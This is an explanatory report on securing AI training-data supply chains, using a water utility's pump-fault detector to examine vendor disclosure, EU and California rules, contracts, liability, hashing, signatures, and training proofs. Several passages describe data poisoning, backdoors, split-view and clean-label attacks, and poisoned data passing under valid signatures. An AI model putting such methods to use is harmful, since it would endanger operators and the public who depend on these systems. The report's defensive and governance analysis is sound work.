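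Hosting covers where the data is stored, who runs the storage and which subcontractors can reach it. The risk is that people unknown to the operator can alter the data. A vendor might rent storage in one country and send recordings to a labelling firm in another, which keeps its own copy and returns an edited one. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies warn that foreign businesses may have to obey directions from their governments that conflict with a customer's interests. A utility that buys from two vendors to be safe also gains little if both send their recordings to the same undisclosed labelling firm.

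Protection covers access control, change logs and breach history. Access control determines how many people could have changed a label, and change logs determine whether the vendor could find out afterwards. A vendor that keeps no logs can truthfully say it knows of no tampering, even if some occurred. Breach history shows whether outsiders had an opportunity to tamper with the data only if the vendor also explains what they could change. Mercor has not explained this publicly.

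### What model developers publish

Most evidence on disclosure concerns companies that make large models, because researchers can read what those companies publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The average score was just under 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37.

Training data was one of the weakest areas. On average, companies earned 31% of the available points for explaining how they acquired their data, and 15% for disclosing its basic properties, such as its size, languages and subjects. Eight of the 13 companies disclosed none of the five properties. On acquisition, IBM scored 100%, Google 33%, Anthropic 25% and OpenAI 8%, while xAI, Mistral and Midjourney scored zero. Only IBM named the sources of its licensed data, although the press has reported many licensing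 deals.

The 17-point drop probably overstates how much less companies disclose. Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, kept only nine unchanged and deliberately made several stricter. They also added Chinese companies. Only seven companies submitted their own reports, compared with 14 a year earlier, and companies that do so score considerably higher.

*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) gives a better measure of the direction of disclosure because it applied the same 24 indicators to every model. It examined 41 releases from 17 families and compared each release with the next in its family. The score fell in 11 of the 24 comparisons, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. The report on Meta's first Llama model named its data sources and gave the proportion of each. Later Llama reports described the sources only broadly, even when they explained the processing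 in more detail.

A developer's score can fall even if it hasn't withdrawn any documents, because Islam and Zaman counted earlier information only if the developer stated that it still applied to the new release. This rule is strict, but it is sensible for operators, who can't assume that version 3 used the same data as version 2 just because nobody mentioned a change.

Access to a model's weights doesn't make up for missing disclosure. The 27 releases that came with weights but little else averaged 5.2 points out of 24, and only five of them adequately described how the developer acquired the data. The 14 releases that also came with training code and data resources averaged 16.1. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, found full documentation of how the developer curated the data for only seven of its 39 models. About half had no information on measures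 against unsuitable training data, and some fine-tuned models lacked documentation for their base models.

Records of individual datasets have been unreliable too. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who traced the history of more than 1,800 text datasets, found that popular hosting sites omitted licences over 70% of the time and had error rates above 50%. A record of who labelled each row is much harder to keep than a licence, which is a single line describing the whole dataset.

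All these figures concern construction. None of the 100 indicators in Wan and colleagues' index covers where a company stores its training data, who can change it or whether anyone has. The closest indicators concern theft of the model's weights and security incidents involving the model. Eight of the 13 companies described how they prevent theft of the weights, so some companies evidently believe they can publish some security information without helping an intruder. Large customers and the customers of data vendors may learn more in private than these studies could measure.

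### Why vendors keep quiet

Vendors have some good reasons for secrecy, but most apply more to public disclosure than to disclosure to an auditor or a single customer.

The trade-secret argument is strongest for how a dataset is built. Any competitor can hire labellers, so a data vendor's advantage lies in knowing which recordings to collect, what to tell the labellers and what to throw away. If the vendor published those methods, a rival could copy them for free. xAI, which makes the Grok models, made the trade-secret argument when it sued California over the state's disclosure law. According to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), the company said training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public".

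An operator doesn't need most of the vendor's recipe. A list of who can write to the storage, a dated record of changes and a history of breaches would be of little use to a rival. The vendor can describe its sources and filters under a confidentiality agreement, which generally preserves trade-secret protection. IBM's perfect score on data shows that a company can publish a great deal and stay in business. But IBM may have had less to lose than the leading laboratories, because it put the total cost of one of its Granite 3 models at $10 million, a small fraction of their budgets.

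One company told Wan and colleagues that it would not take part in the index because it considered this kind of transparency inappropriate for companies that sell to enterprises. That reason is hard to accept, since the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all focus on enterprise customers.

Client confidentiality is a more serious obstacle for a data vendor. A vendor may work for several competing laboratories, and one laboratory's labelling instructions could reveal what its next model will do. The vendor therefore can't let customers browse its storage, but it can give each customer the records for that customer's own data and let an independent auditor examine the shared systems. A refusal can still be useful if it is specific. Wan and colleagues gave credit to companies that lacked a piece of information but named the supplier that had it, because outsiders then knew whom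 to ask.

Publishing labellers' names and locations would expose them to harassment and fraud, and thieves have already taken identity documents from Mercor. But an operator rarely needs names. If the vendor gives each labeller a permanent number, the operator can find everything one labeller marked and check it.

Copyright may be vendors' most expensive worry about disclosure. Anthropic settled one lawsuit, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion, and Wan and colleagues see the continuing litigation as a general incentive to say little about training data. Confidential disclosure helps less here, because a court may order a customer or an auditor to hand over what it received. But a vendor's silence shifts part of the risk to the operator. If a lawsuit forces the vendor to delete some of its data, the next version of the model will be trained on a different dataset, and the operator may never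 learn why it behaves differently. A vendor can still describe its access controls without naming the books in its training data.

The remaining worry is that publishing filters helps attackers. Koh and colleagues' experiments support this, since their attacks beat the filters by accounting for the exact filtering rules. Secrecy gives only partial protection, because a labeller can submit a few odd examples and see which ones the vendor rejects. A vendor could keep its thresholds private but tell customers what share of planted examples its filters caught, and show the rules to an auditor.

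The vendor often chooses and pays the auditor, and each audit covers only a particular period. It is much easier for an auditor to confirm that logs exist and that few people have access than to confirm that no label was deliberately falsified. A customer who wants the information directly needs enough bargaining power to obtain it and staff who can interpret it, and a small water utility may have neither.

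### What governments advise buyers to demand

In December 2025 cybersecurity agencies from seven countries, including Australia and the United States, published joint guidance on AI in operational technology, meaning equipment that controls physical processes such as pumping. They tell operators of critical infrastructure to demand from vendors:

- a contract that requires explicit details of the product's AI features
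- a software bill of materials, and an account of where the models come from and where they run
- notice if the vendor finds signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action
- a policy on the vendor's use of the operator's data, covering location, encryption and storage
- control over when to switch AI features on or off

The agencies also advise operators to obtain proof of regular security audits if they don't conduct their own, and to write access controls, incident response and audit capabilities into cloud contracts.

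The demand for notice is probably the most valuable item on the list for the utility. It would cover a discovery that the detector misses faults in one pump model, even if the vendor did not know whether the cause was poisoned data, drift or a bad sensor. The list is weaker on purchased data. Much of the guidance on data concerns the operator's own readings and what a vendor might do with them. The agencies do not tell operators to ask who labelled the vendor's training data or who could have changed it.

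The May 2025 guidance from NSA and its partners deals with that data more directly. They advise buyers to "strongly consider" requiring the same certificate for a dataset as for a foundation model, stating that it contains no known compromised data. They also want the people who assemble a dataset to certify, to the best of their ability, that it contained no malicious or inaccurate material when it was published.

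This last certificate is broader because it also covers material the signer doesn't know about, but only to the extent of the signer's ability and only as of the day of publication. A list of image URLs could be correctly certified in January and link to an attacker's images by June.

Neither document is binding. The December guidance includes a disclaimer that all actions under it are voluntary, and the May guidance consists of recommendations. A vendor that refuses every request may lose the sale but breaks no rule. An operator can still copy the agencies' wording into a tender, and vendors may take it more seriously than a request the operator wrote itself.

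### Duties under the EU AI Act

Under the AI Act, a "provider" develops an AI system or model, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. This includes system vendors. A "deployer" uses the system and corresponds to an operator. Most of the duties relevant to poisoned data fall on providers of high-risk systems.

Article 10 requires these providers to manage their training, validation and testing data, including where it came from and how they labelled, cleaned and updated it. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, to the best extent possible, free of errors. Article 15(5) is the Act's most direct rule on poisoning. It requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on the training data or on pre-trained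 components. Because the rule refers to unauthorised third parties, it does not clearly cover an authorised labeller who deliberately mislabels data.

Under Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies a model, tool, service, component or process for it must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The list does not mention datasets. Labelling counts as a service, and a dataset may well count as a component, but a reluctant data vendor could dispute that. Suppliers of free and open-source components, other than general-purpose models, are exempt. The operator is not a party to the agreement and has no right under this article to read it.

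None of these three articles applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments in force since 27 July, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product. The European Union postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, according to the official text.

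The amendments also narrow which systems count as high-risk. AI in the supply of water is high-risk only if it is a safety component, and a system that optimises performance or improves efficiency no longer qualifies unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A detector that saves the utility money on repairs would probably fall outside the rules, while one that protects the pumps supplying a hospital might be covered. If the detector came built into the pump as a safety component of machinery, it would fall under separate machinery rules that the European Commission still has to write.

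A vendor that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the new date can also keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. The utility could therefore buy a detector in 2029 that never had to comply with Article 10. It is unclear from the official explanation whether retraining on a new batch of data counts as a significant design change, which matters a great deal for a product that the vendor retrains every quarter.

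Article 53(1)(d), which already applies, requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content they used for training. It took effect in August 2025 for new models, and providers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* points out that the postponement is limited to Chapter III of the Act, and Article 53 is in Chapter V.

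### California's training-data law

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems to post documentation about their training data on their websites. It applies to systems that are "publicly available to Californians for use" (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026). The law lists twelve topics. Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026) reports that these include the sources of the data, the collection dates and whether collection continues. Developers must also disclose any copyrighted or personal material, whether they cleaned or modified the data, and whether they used synthetic data.

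The required disclosures cover much of the construction gap, but only in outline. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) calls the statute "modest on its face" because it asks for high-level summaries. An illustrator might learn which dataset to check for a drawing, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). Storage, access and tampering are not among the twelve topics. The law does not cover the utility's pump detector, because the detector does not generate content and the public can't use it.

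xAI is challenging even this modest duty in court, arguing that the law destroys trade secrets and compels speech. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend enforcement against the company while the case continues. He found that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" but not a likelihood, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026). The company put its appeal to the Ninth Circuit on 18 November, and the court had not published a decision by 28 November.

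California defends the law as requiring factual information that helps consumers choose between models, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). In a brief supporting the state, AI researchers argued that nobody can meaningfully assess a generative model without basic information about its training data. That claim is right about backdoors, which ordinary tests can easily miss, but it goes too far if it means that tests are useless.

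| Rule | Who has the duty | Who gets the information | What it covers | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 10 | Provider of a high-risk system | Mainly regulators and official assessors | Origin, labelling and quality of data | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 15(5) | Provider of a high-risk system | Mainly regulators and official assessors | Measures against poisoning | December 2027 or August 2028 |
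| AI Act, Article 25(4) | Provider and its suppliers | The provider | Whatever the provider needs to comply | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 53(1)(d) | Provider of a general-purpose model | The public | Summary of training content | August 2025; August 2027 for older models |
| California, AB 2013 | Developer of a public generative system | The public | High-level summary of datasets | January 2026 |

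An operator therefore gets very little security information from these rules. The fullest account goes into the technical documentation for a high-risk system, which is meant for authorities and assessors checking compliance. Small and medium-sized companies may write a simplified version. The operator's best source will be the instructions for use under Article 13 of the AI Act, which must include the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested and, where appropriate, relevant information about the training data. The utility might learn from them that its vendor had tested for poisoning, but the vendor need not disclose how many people could edit the labels. Article 13 also now applies from the later dates.

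### What a contract can add

The law doesn't require the vendor to give the operator most of this information, so the operator has to bargain for it. The table lists terms the utility could ask for.

| Term | What the vendor would promise | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty about the data | The data came from the stated sources and contains no known poison | It rewards a vendor that never looks |
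| Warranty about the process | Only named roles can change records, and a log captures every change | Honest staff can still miss a dishonest colleague |
| Audit right | The operator or an auditor may inspect logs, instructions and access lists | It stops at the vendor's door unless subcontractors accept it too |
| Notice of changes | Warning before a new source, labelling rule, contractor, filter or synthetic share | Frequent notices of trivial changes hide the important ones |
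| Notice of breaches | Prompt warning of any unauthorised access to systems that hold the data | The vendor must first discover the access |

A vendor's promise about its process is usually more useful than a promise about its data. An auditor can check whether the vendor keeps a log, but even the vendor can't know that none of a million labels was deliberately falsified. The contract's breach clause should require the vendor to report unauthorized access as well as proven changes to the data, even if the intruder saw no personal information. Otherwise the vendor could wait months for proof that someone had changed a label, while its customers kept training on the data.

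The usual quality clause offers almost no protection against poisoning. If a contract allows 1% of labels to be wrong, which is a demanding standard for human work, a million recordings can include 10,000 wrong labels. An attacker who altered 250 labels would use a fortieth of that allowance, so the vendor could still deliver fewer errors than the contract permits.

The utility that bought a finished detector has a contract with the system vendor, which has a separate contract with the data vendor. The utility's audit and notice rights cover the data only if the system vendor has obtained the same rights from the data vendor, because the system vendor can't pass on information it has no right to receive. The utility should ask whether the system vendor has these rights before signing.

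### Why liability is hard to prove

Suppose a pump fails without an alarm, and the utility suspects poisoned data. To recover its losses from the vendor, the utility would normally have to prove that someone altered the data, that the vendor was responsible, and that the alteration caused this failure to go unnoticed.

The evidence for the alteration is in the vendor's files. If nobody kept a copy of the original recordings, an altered label may look like an honest mistake. It is just as hard to establish who was responsible. The data could have been changed at the labelling firm, in the data vendor's storage, on the way to the system vendor or after it arrived, and each company has an interest in blaming the next. Without a fixed record of what each party handed over, none of them can prove its case.

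Causation has a statistical difficulty as well, because a sound detector also misses some failures. Let m₀ be the share of failing pumps that a clean detector would miss and m₁ the share that the poisoned one misses. If poison only adds misses and never prevents one, the chance that it caused a particular miss is:

(m₁ − m₀)/m₁

If poisoning raised the miss rate from 10% to 60%, the chance that it caused a given miss is 83%. If it raised the rate from 10% to 15%, the chance is only 33%, because ten of every 15 missed failures would have been missed anyway. Civil courts in the United States and England generally ask whether a cause is more likely than not, so on these figures alone the utility would win only if the poison had more than doubled the miss rate. An attacker who wanted to stay hidden would choose a smaller effect, which would unintentionally protect the vendor from liability.

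The utility would also have to measure those rates. It would need records of about 144 failing pumps of the affected kind for a rise from 10% to 15% to equal two standard errors, far more than most utilities will ever have. A more direct test is to retrain the detector without the suspect recordings and see whether it then raises an alarm for the pump that failed. That requires the data, the training code and the original settings, so the contract should require the vendors to keep all three and to run the test if the utility asks.

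A well-written contract can avoid part of this problem by tying remedies to facts that are easier to prove. If the vendor changed its labelling firm without notice, or kept no log, the utility can show that from dates and documents. The contract could let the utility end the agreement, get its money back or have the detector retrained at the vendor's expense, even if nobody finds out why the pump failed.

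## What can hashes, signatures and data inventories prove?

If every company in the chain kept a hash of each dataset it received and passed on, the parties to a dispute could find out where the files had changed. Hashes, signatures and change logs can prove that a dataset is the one the vendor released, and sometimes who changed it before then, but they can't prove that it was sound when released. The Australian Signals Directorate notes in its guidance that checksums and signatures verify data only against its source and don't cover changes made before publication.

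| Record | What a successful check establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file is identical to the one that produced the hash | Whether that file was sound |
| Digital signature | Someone with a particular key signed this exact file | Whether the signer examined the file, or had stolen the key |
| Append-only change log | Nobody has rewritten old entries since an outsider last copied the log's newest hash | Changes that nobody logged, and whether the logged ones were honest |
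| AI bill of materials | If signed, that the vendor declared these contents | Whether the list is complete and true |

### Hashes

SHA-256, a common hash function, always turns the same file into the same 64-character code. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 code.

The vendor hashes the finished dataset and sends the hash to the buyer through a separate channel from the data. The buyer hashes the files that arrived and compares the two hashes. The separate channel matters because an intruder who can replace a dataset on a download page can usually replace a hash on the same page.

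A single hash for a million recordings shows only that something changed. With a hash for each recording and its label, the buyer can list which ones the vendor altered, added or removed since the last delivery. This would expose many undisclosed changes, but not the reasons for them. The buyer can compute these hashes whenever data arrives, without the vendor's cooperation.

If a labeller marks a failing pump "healthy" on Monday and the vendor hashes the dataset on Tuesday, every later check against that hash will pass with the false label in place. The check will fail if somebody corrects the label on Wednesday.

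### Hash checks on web images

Hashes can stop split-view poisoning, in which an attacker takes over a web address after the supplier has listed it. The NSA advises suppliers to attach a hash to every item they list, and developers to discard any download that doesn't match. The attacker can't make a different file with the same hash, so the attack fails unless the attacker already controlled the address when the supplier visited it.

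A strict hash check shrinks the dataset, because it also rejects images that websites have harmlessly resized or recompressed. It may remove some kinds of images more than others. If news sites recompress their pictures more often than hobbyists do, for example, the developer will lose a larger share of the news photographs.

A developer could use a looser comparison that accepts images that look nearly the same. This would keep the resized pictures, but it could also let in clean-label poison, which may differ only slightly from the original. NSA suggests that suppliers periodically download the images again, check whether the changed ones are clean, and remove or flag those that aren't. That preserves more of the dataset, but someone has to judge every changed image, and there may be millions.

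### Signatures and change logs

A digital signature depends on a pair of linked keys. The vendor keeps the private key secret and publishes the public one. To sign a dataset, the vendor's software computes the dataset's hash and combines it with the private key. The buyer's software then uses the public key to check that the signature matches the dataset. An intruder who replaces the files can't produce a valid signature without the private key. The buyer also needs to know that the public key belongs to the vendor, so the NSA recommends using certificate authorities, organisations that confirm who owns a key.

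The NSA wants vendors to sign the original data and anyone who revises it to sign the revision. If some recordings have false labels, the vendor can look up whose key signed the changes. This narrows the search but doesn't prove who was responsible, because an intruder may have used an employee's key, or the employee may have followed a bad instruction.

NSA also advises quantum-resistant signatures, since a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could forge most of the signatures in common use. NIST published standards for two such methods in August 2024. For most data vendors, though, stolen keys are a more immediate danger.

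In an append-only change log, people can add entries but not edit them. Each entry contains the hash of the one before. Suppose entry 57 records that an engineer relabelled 40 recordings on 3 March. If someone later edits that entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 58. Repairing entry 58 breaks the link to entry 59, and so on to the end of the log.

NSA recommends a signed log of this kind so that no single party can secretly manipulate the data. This works only if someone outside the vendor keeps a copy of the newest hash. A vendor with the only copy could delete entry 57, recompute every later hash, and present a log with no broken links. The buyer could prevent this by asking for the newest hash with every delivery, which takes almost no effort and reveals none of the vendor's methods.

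A log also misses changes made outside the system that writes it. According to the Australian Signals Directorate, tools that would show every change to a dataset since its creation are still in development.

### What an AI bill of materials contains

The water utility bought a finished detector, so it may not know which dataset to ask about. An AI bill of materials could list the vibration dataset with its version and hash, the data vendor, any base model, and the software libraries used in training.

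The two main formats for software inventories both have fields for datasets. CycloneDX, which OWASP maintains, has let vendors list datasets as components since version 1.5 in 2023. An entry can describe a dataset's contents, how sensitive they are and who is responsible for them. SPDX, a Linux Foundation format, added a dataset profile in version 3.0 in 2024. Its fields include size, collection process, preprocessing, known biases, sensors and update method. The sensor field would help the utility, because a detector can mistake one sensor's background hum for a sign of failure. But a vendor could fill in all these fields truthfully without identifying who labelled each recording or who could have changed the labels.

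The vendor writes the list, so its accuracy depends on the vendor's records and honesty. It is most useful after somebody discovers a problem. If a data vendor announces that version 4 of a dataset was poisoned, operators with complete lists can quickly find out whether their products used it. Many lists would probably have gaps, since model developers rarely name their data sources.

The Australian Signals Directorate expects these lists to help with reproducible builds, in which a developer releases the components and instructions, and the buyer builds the final model and compares its checksum with the developer's. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that this doesn't work for trained models because small differences in rounding and in the order of calculations add up over millions of training steps, so two untampered runs on the same data produce different parameters. A mismatched checksum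 therefore doesn't show that a model was tampered with, although it would for software that builds identically every time.

### Valid signatures on malicious software

In June 2026, attackers published malicious software with genuine signatures under the name of Red Hat, a business software company. The attack, called Miasma, did not involve training data, but a vendor that signs its datasets automatically could be vulnerable in much the same way.

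The affected packages were on npm, a public registry of JavaScript software. An automated system that publishes a package there can attach a provenance attestation, a signed statement of the source repository and build procedure that produced the package. These attestations follow a framework called SLSA.

According to Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026), a malicious code editor extension gave the attackers control of an account on GitHub, the site where the company kept the source code. *Miasma* (2026), an analysis by the security company Wiz, reports that the attackers used the account, which belonged to a Red Hat employee, to add their own publishing procedure without a code review. The procedure requested a temporary identity token from GitHub and used it to publish altered packages with valid attestations.

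Microsoft's *Preinstall persistence inside Red Hat npm Miasma credential stealing campaign* (2026) confirms that the malicious Red Hat packages "carried authentic provenance signatures". Microsoft counted 32 packages and more than 90 malicious versions. The malware stole passwords and access keys, then tried to spread by altering other packages its victims maintained. Microsoft describes the provenance on those later packages as forged, but the attestations on Red Hat's packages were genuine. Red Hat found that none of its released products contained the malicious versions.

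Wiz found that the packages didn't match the source code. A data buyer has no equivalent of source code to check labels against, so the closest it can get is relabeling a sample.

SLSA (2026), the project behind the framework, analysed a similar attack from May on the TanStack family of packages. The attackers took an identity token from the build system's memory and published 84 malicious package files. The attestations correctly named the repository, the build service and the procedure, so a user who checked all three would have accepted the files. However, both runs that published the files had ended in failure, which was a warning sign.

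SLSA's stricter Level 3 requires the build service to isolate builds from one another and keep signing keys out of their reach. The SLSA project says this would have blocked the method used against TanStack. It also says npm's attestations meet only Level 2, contrary to several news reports. Level 3 would probably not have stopped Miasma, because the attackers used a real account to add a malicious procedure. A rule that accepted only reviewed changes would have been more relevant.

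If a data vendor's system signs every release automatically, it can sign tampered data. An intruder with a labelling manager's password could relabel failing pumps an hour before the release, and the signature would still be genuine. Cesarano and Monperrus describe the equivalent attack on models, in which an attacker who controls a training cluster produces a backdoored model with a valid chain of attestations. A data vendor can make such tampering harder by having a second person approve large label changes before the system signs the release.

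### Proving which data trained a model

A vendor's signatures on a dataset and a model don't prove that the model was trained on that dataset. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a "proof of training data" as a procedure by which a developer can convince a verifier of which data produced a model's parameters.

The developer gives the verifier a transcript of the training run, consisting of the data, the code and settings, and checkpoints saved along the way. Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original, so Choi and colleagues combine three cheaper tests:

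1. **Starting point and order.** The developer hashes every record, joins the hashes to a number r of its choice, and hashes the result to get a seed:

   seed = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

Here H is the hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the records and ∘ means joining end to end. The seed sets the model's initial parameters and the order of the records. Changing one record gives an unrelated order, so a developer can't easily take a finished model and invent a false dataset that fits it.

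2. **Memorisation.** A model usually has a smaller error on records it has just trained on than on unseen ones. For a record d and a checkpoint W, the verifier calculates:

   M(d, W) = average error on unseen records − error on d

   This value should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on d.

3. **Partial retraining.** The verifier retrains the model from one checkpoint to the next and checks that the result is close to the one reported. It can't demand an exact match, because the hardware introduces small variations.

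The first two tests can use 1% of the records and need about 1.3% as much computing as the original training. The researchers tried their methods mainly on GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters. They could detect transcripts that joined two different runs or contained invented checkpoints, and flag runs that skipped some of the declared data.

Undeclared extra data is harder to find, and it is one way a dishonest developer could plant a backdoor. Verifiers can't test whether the model memorised records they don't know about. Retraining can reveal these records, but only in the part of the run that the verifiers repeat. The GPT-2 run had 18 segments, so if only one was altered, a verifier who retrained three at random would have a one-in-six chance of picking it. Large additions also change the parameters by a suspicious amount, which shows the verifier where to look. Small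 additions may not, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect inserted backdoors.

The method also doesn't test whether the declared data is sound, so an honest developer's transcript will pass even if that data includes a data vendor's 250 poisoned recordings. The verifier also needs access to the data, code and parameters, and hardware that can repeat parts of the training run. A system vendor might give an auditor this access but is unlikely to give it to a customer such as the water utility.

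### Proofs from secure hardware

Secure hardware could let a customer check which dataset trained a model without seeing the dataset or the model. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer that the rest of the machine can't read or alter, even if an intruder controls the operating system. The hardware can also sign a report of the program that ran inside this environment, and anyone who trusts the chip's maker can check the report.

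In *PAL*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) used an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU (a chip that does most of the calculation in training) with these features. Someone could swap a record in a dataset on an ordinary disk between the check and the training, so their software hashed each record as the training program read it.

Training usually reads records in random order, so an ordinary running hash would differ each time. The software turned each record and its position in the dataset into a number, then multiplied the numbers together. The product is the same in any reading order, but it changes if someone replaces a record or swaps the positions of two records in the dataset. The signed report then links the dataset's hash to the model's hash.

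With the data on disk, this added 5.9% to the time needed to train GPT-2, and at most 2.3% to the time needed to fine-tune three models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. These figures exclude the overhead of the secure mode itself, because the comparison runs used it too. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports that the encrypted link between processor and GPU adds less than 7% overhead when an 8-billion-parameter model answers requests. We can't infer the overhead for training from that figure, because training moves data differently.

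Chantasantitam and colleagues used a single GPU, left training across several machines to future work, and did not consider physical attacks on the hardware. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell systems also encrypt the links between GPUs, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), so the protection can cover several GPUs in one system. Cesarano and Monperrus wrote in 2026 that hardware-backed proof did not yet exist at the scale of the largest training runs. It is much more realistic for a pump detector or a fine-tuned model of moderate size.

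Many computers have secure hardware only in the main processor. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) calls full-scale training inside such hardware "often impractical", especially for large models. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem by training on ordinary hardware and checking samples afterwards. The training provider divides the run into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model and a few training steps, and sends the client hashes of the values at the edges of each block. The client later picks some blocks at random. A secure processor on the provider's side recomputes them and reports whether the results agree, so the client never sees the parameters.

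This method would suit an operator that sends its own data to a hosted fine-tuning service. If the provider had falsified 1% of the blocks, 300 random checks would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them, but only a 3% chance if it had falsified one block in 10,000. The method starts from a base model whose hash the provider publishes, so it can't reveal whether that base model was already poisoned.

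Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid the need to trust a chip. They prove mathematically that a computation followed the agreed steps, without revealing its private inputs. They are still far too slow for large models. Jin and colleagues cite a system that added up to 15 minutes to the time a 13-billion-parameter model took to produce one token.

A simpler arrangement could help the water utility. Its system vendor would train the detector on a secure machine and pass on the signed report, while the data vendor would separately sign the hash of the dataset it delivered. If the hashes matched, the utility would know which dataset had trained its detector, without receiving any recordings. If the system vendor cleaned the recordings first, the report would have to cover that step too. Chantasantitam and colleagues' software can do this, although it added about 60% to preprocessing time in their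 test with data on disk. If the data vendor later found false labels in that dataset, the utility would know that its detector had learned from them.

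## How can an operator limit harm from data it cannot inspect?

If the water utility's system vendor refuses to share any information about its training data, the utility can still decide how much depends on the pump-fault detector, test the detector on pumps whose condition the utility already knows, and keep the records it would need to recover from a fault.

### Before purchase

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies tell operators of critical infrastructure to check whether an established technology would meet their needs before they consider AI. For pumps, the obvious alternative is a fixed vibration limit. An engineer takes the limit from the manufacturer's manual, and a simple program raises an alarm when vibration exceeds it, so there is no training data to poison. The limit will probably catch some faults later than a good AI detector would, so the utility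 should test both on data from its own past pump failures. If the limit would have caught 17 of the last 20 in time and the detector 18, the detector may not be worth buying.

The agencies illustrate this assessment with a system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead and is meant to cut downtime by 25%. The only risk they list is that the operator replaces equipment too early. If poisoned training data made the system classify failing equipment as healthy, the operator would leave that equipment in service, so an operator who copies the example should add that risk.

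The operator must next decide what the system may control. The agencies advise limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, and say that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions. They also prefer that operators send data out of the control network rather than give the AI system standing access to that network.

The utility could let its detector add inspections to the schedule but not cancel any. If the detector then wrongly reported a pump as healthy, the utility would be no worse off than before it bought the detector. This is the strongest protection available to a small operator, but it gives up much of the saving, which usually comes from doing fewer routine inspections. As a compromise, the utility could lengthen the interval between inspections slowly, and only for pump models on which the detector has a good record.

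### A test from the operator's own records

The utility's best test material is old recordings of pumps that its technicians later opened, because it knows what was wrong with those pumps. Test records supplied by the vendor may repeat the false labels in the training data. The vendor should never receive the utility's recordings, because it could train the next version on them. A utility with few recordings could pool them with its neighbours or make new ones by fitting worn bearings to a spare pump.

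The buyer also needs time to run the test before committing. US federal agencies are instructed to use contracts that give them "access and time necessary" for an independent evaluation, according to Federal Budget IQ's *White House Shifts AI Policy Direction*. A small utility can ask for the same access and time through a trial period.

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, give the formula for a test that finds no failures. They wrote about side effects in small medical trials, but the calculation is the same. If the detector misses a share π of failing pumps, the chance that it misses none of n independent ones is (1 − π)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time satisfies:

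(1 − π)ⁿ = 0.05, so π = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Failing pumps tested, none missed | Upper limit on the miss rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single miss among 300 pumps would raise the limit on the miss rate from 1% to about 1.6%. Each trial also has to use a failing pump, because a clean result on 300 healthy ones limits only the rate of false alarms. The trials have to be independent too, since 300 recordings of one bad bearing in one week provide little more evidence than one recording. Even a perfect result applies only to pumps like those tested, so it can't rule out a backdoor whose trigger was absent from the test.

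The same rule applies within subgroups, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods. A larger overall test is no substitute for applying the rule to each subgroup. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) considers a system whose failure rate must be below 5%. The system fails in 15% of cases from a subgroup that makes up 1% of the total, and in 2% of the rest. It passes a test of 400 cases 85% of the time, and a test of 1,600 almost every time.

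A tester would need 312 cases from the subgroup to judge the detector's performance on it reliably. Random sampling would need about 31,200 cases to collect that many, so the tester should pick cases from the subgroup deliberately. The utility will never have 312 failures of one rare pump model, but it can keep that model on the old inspection schedule, whatever the detector's overall score.

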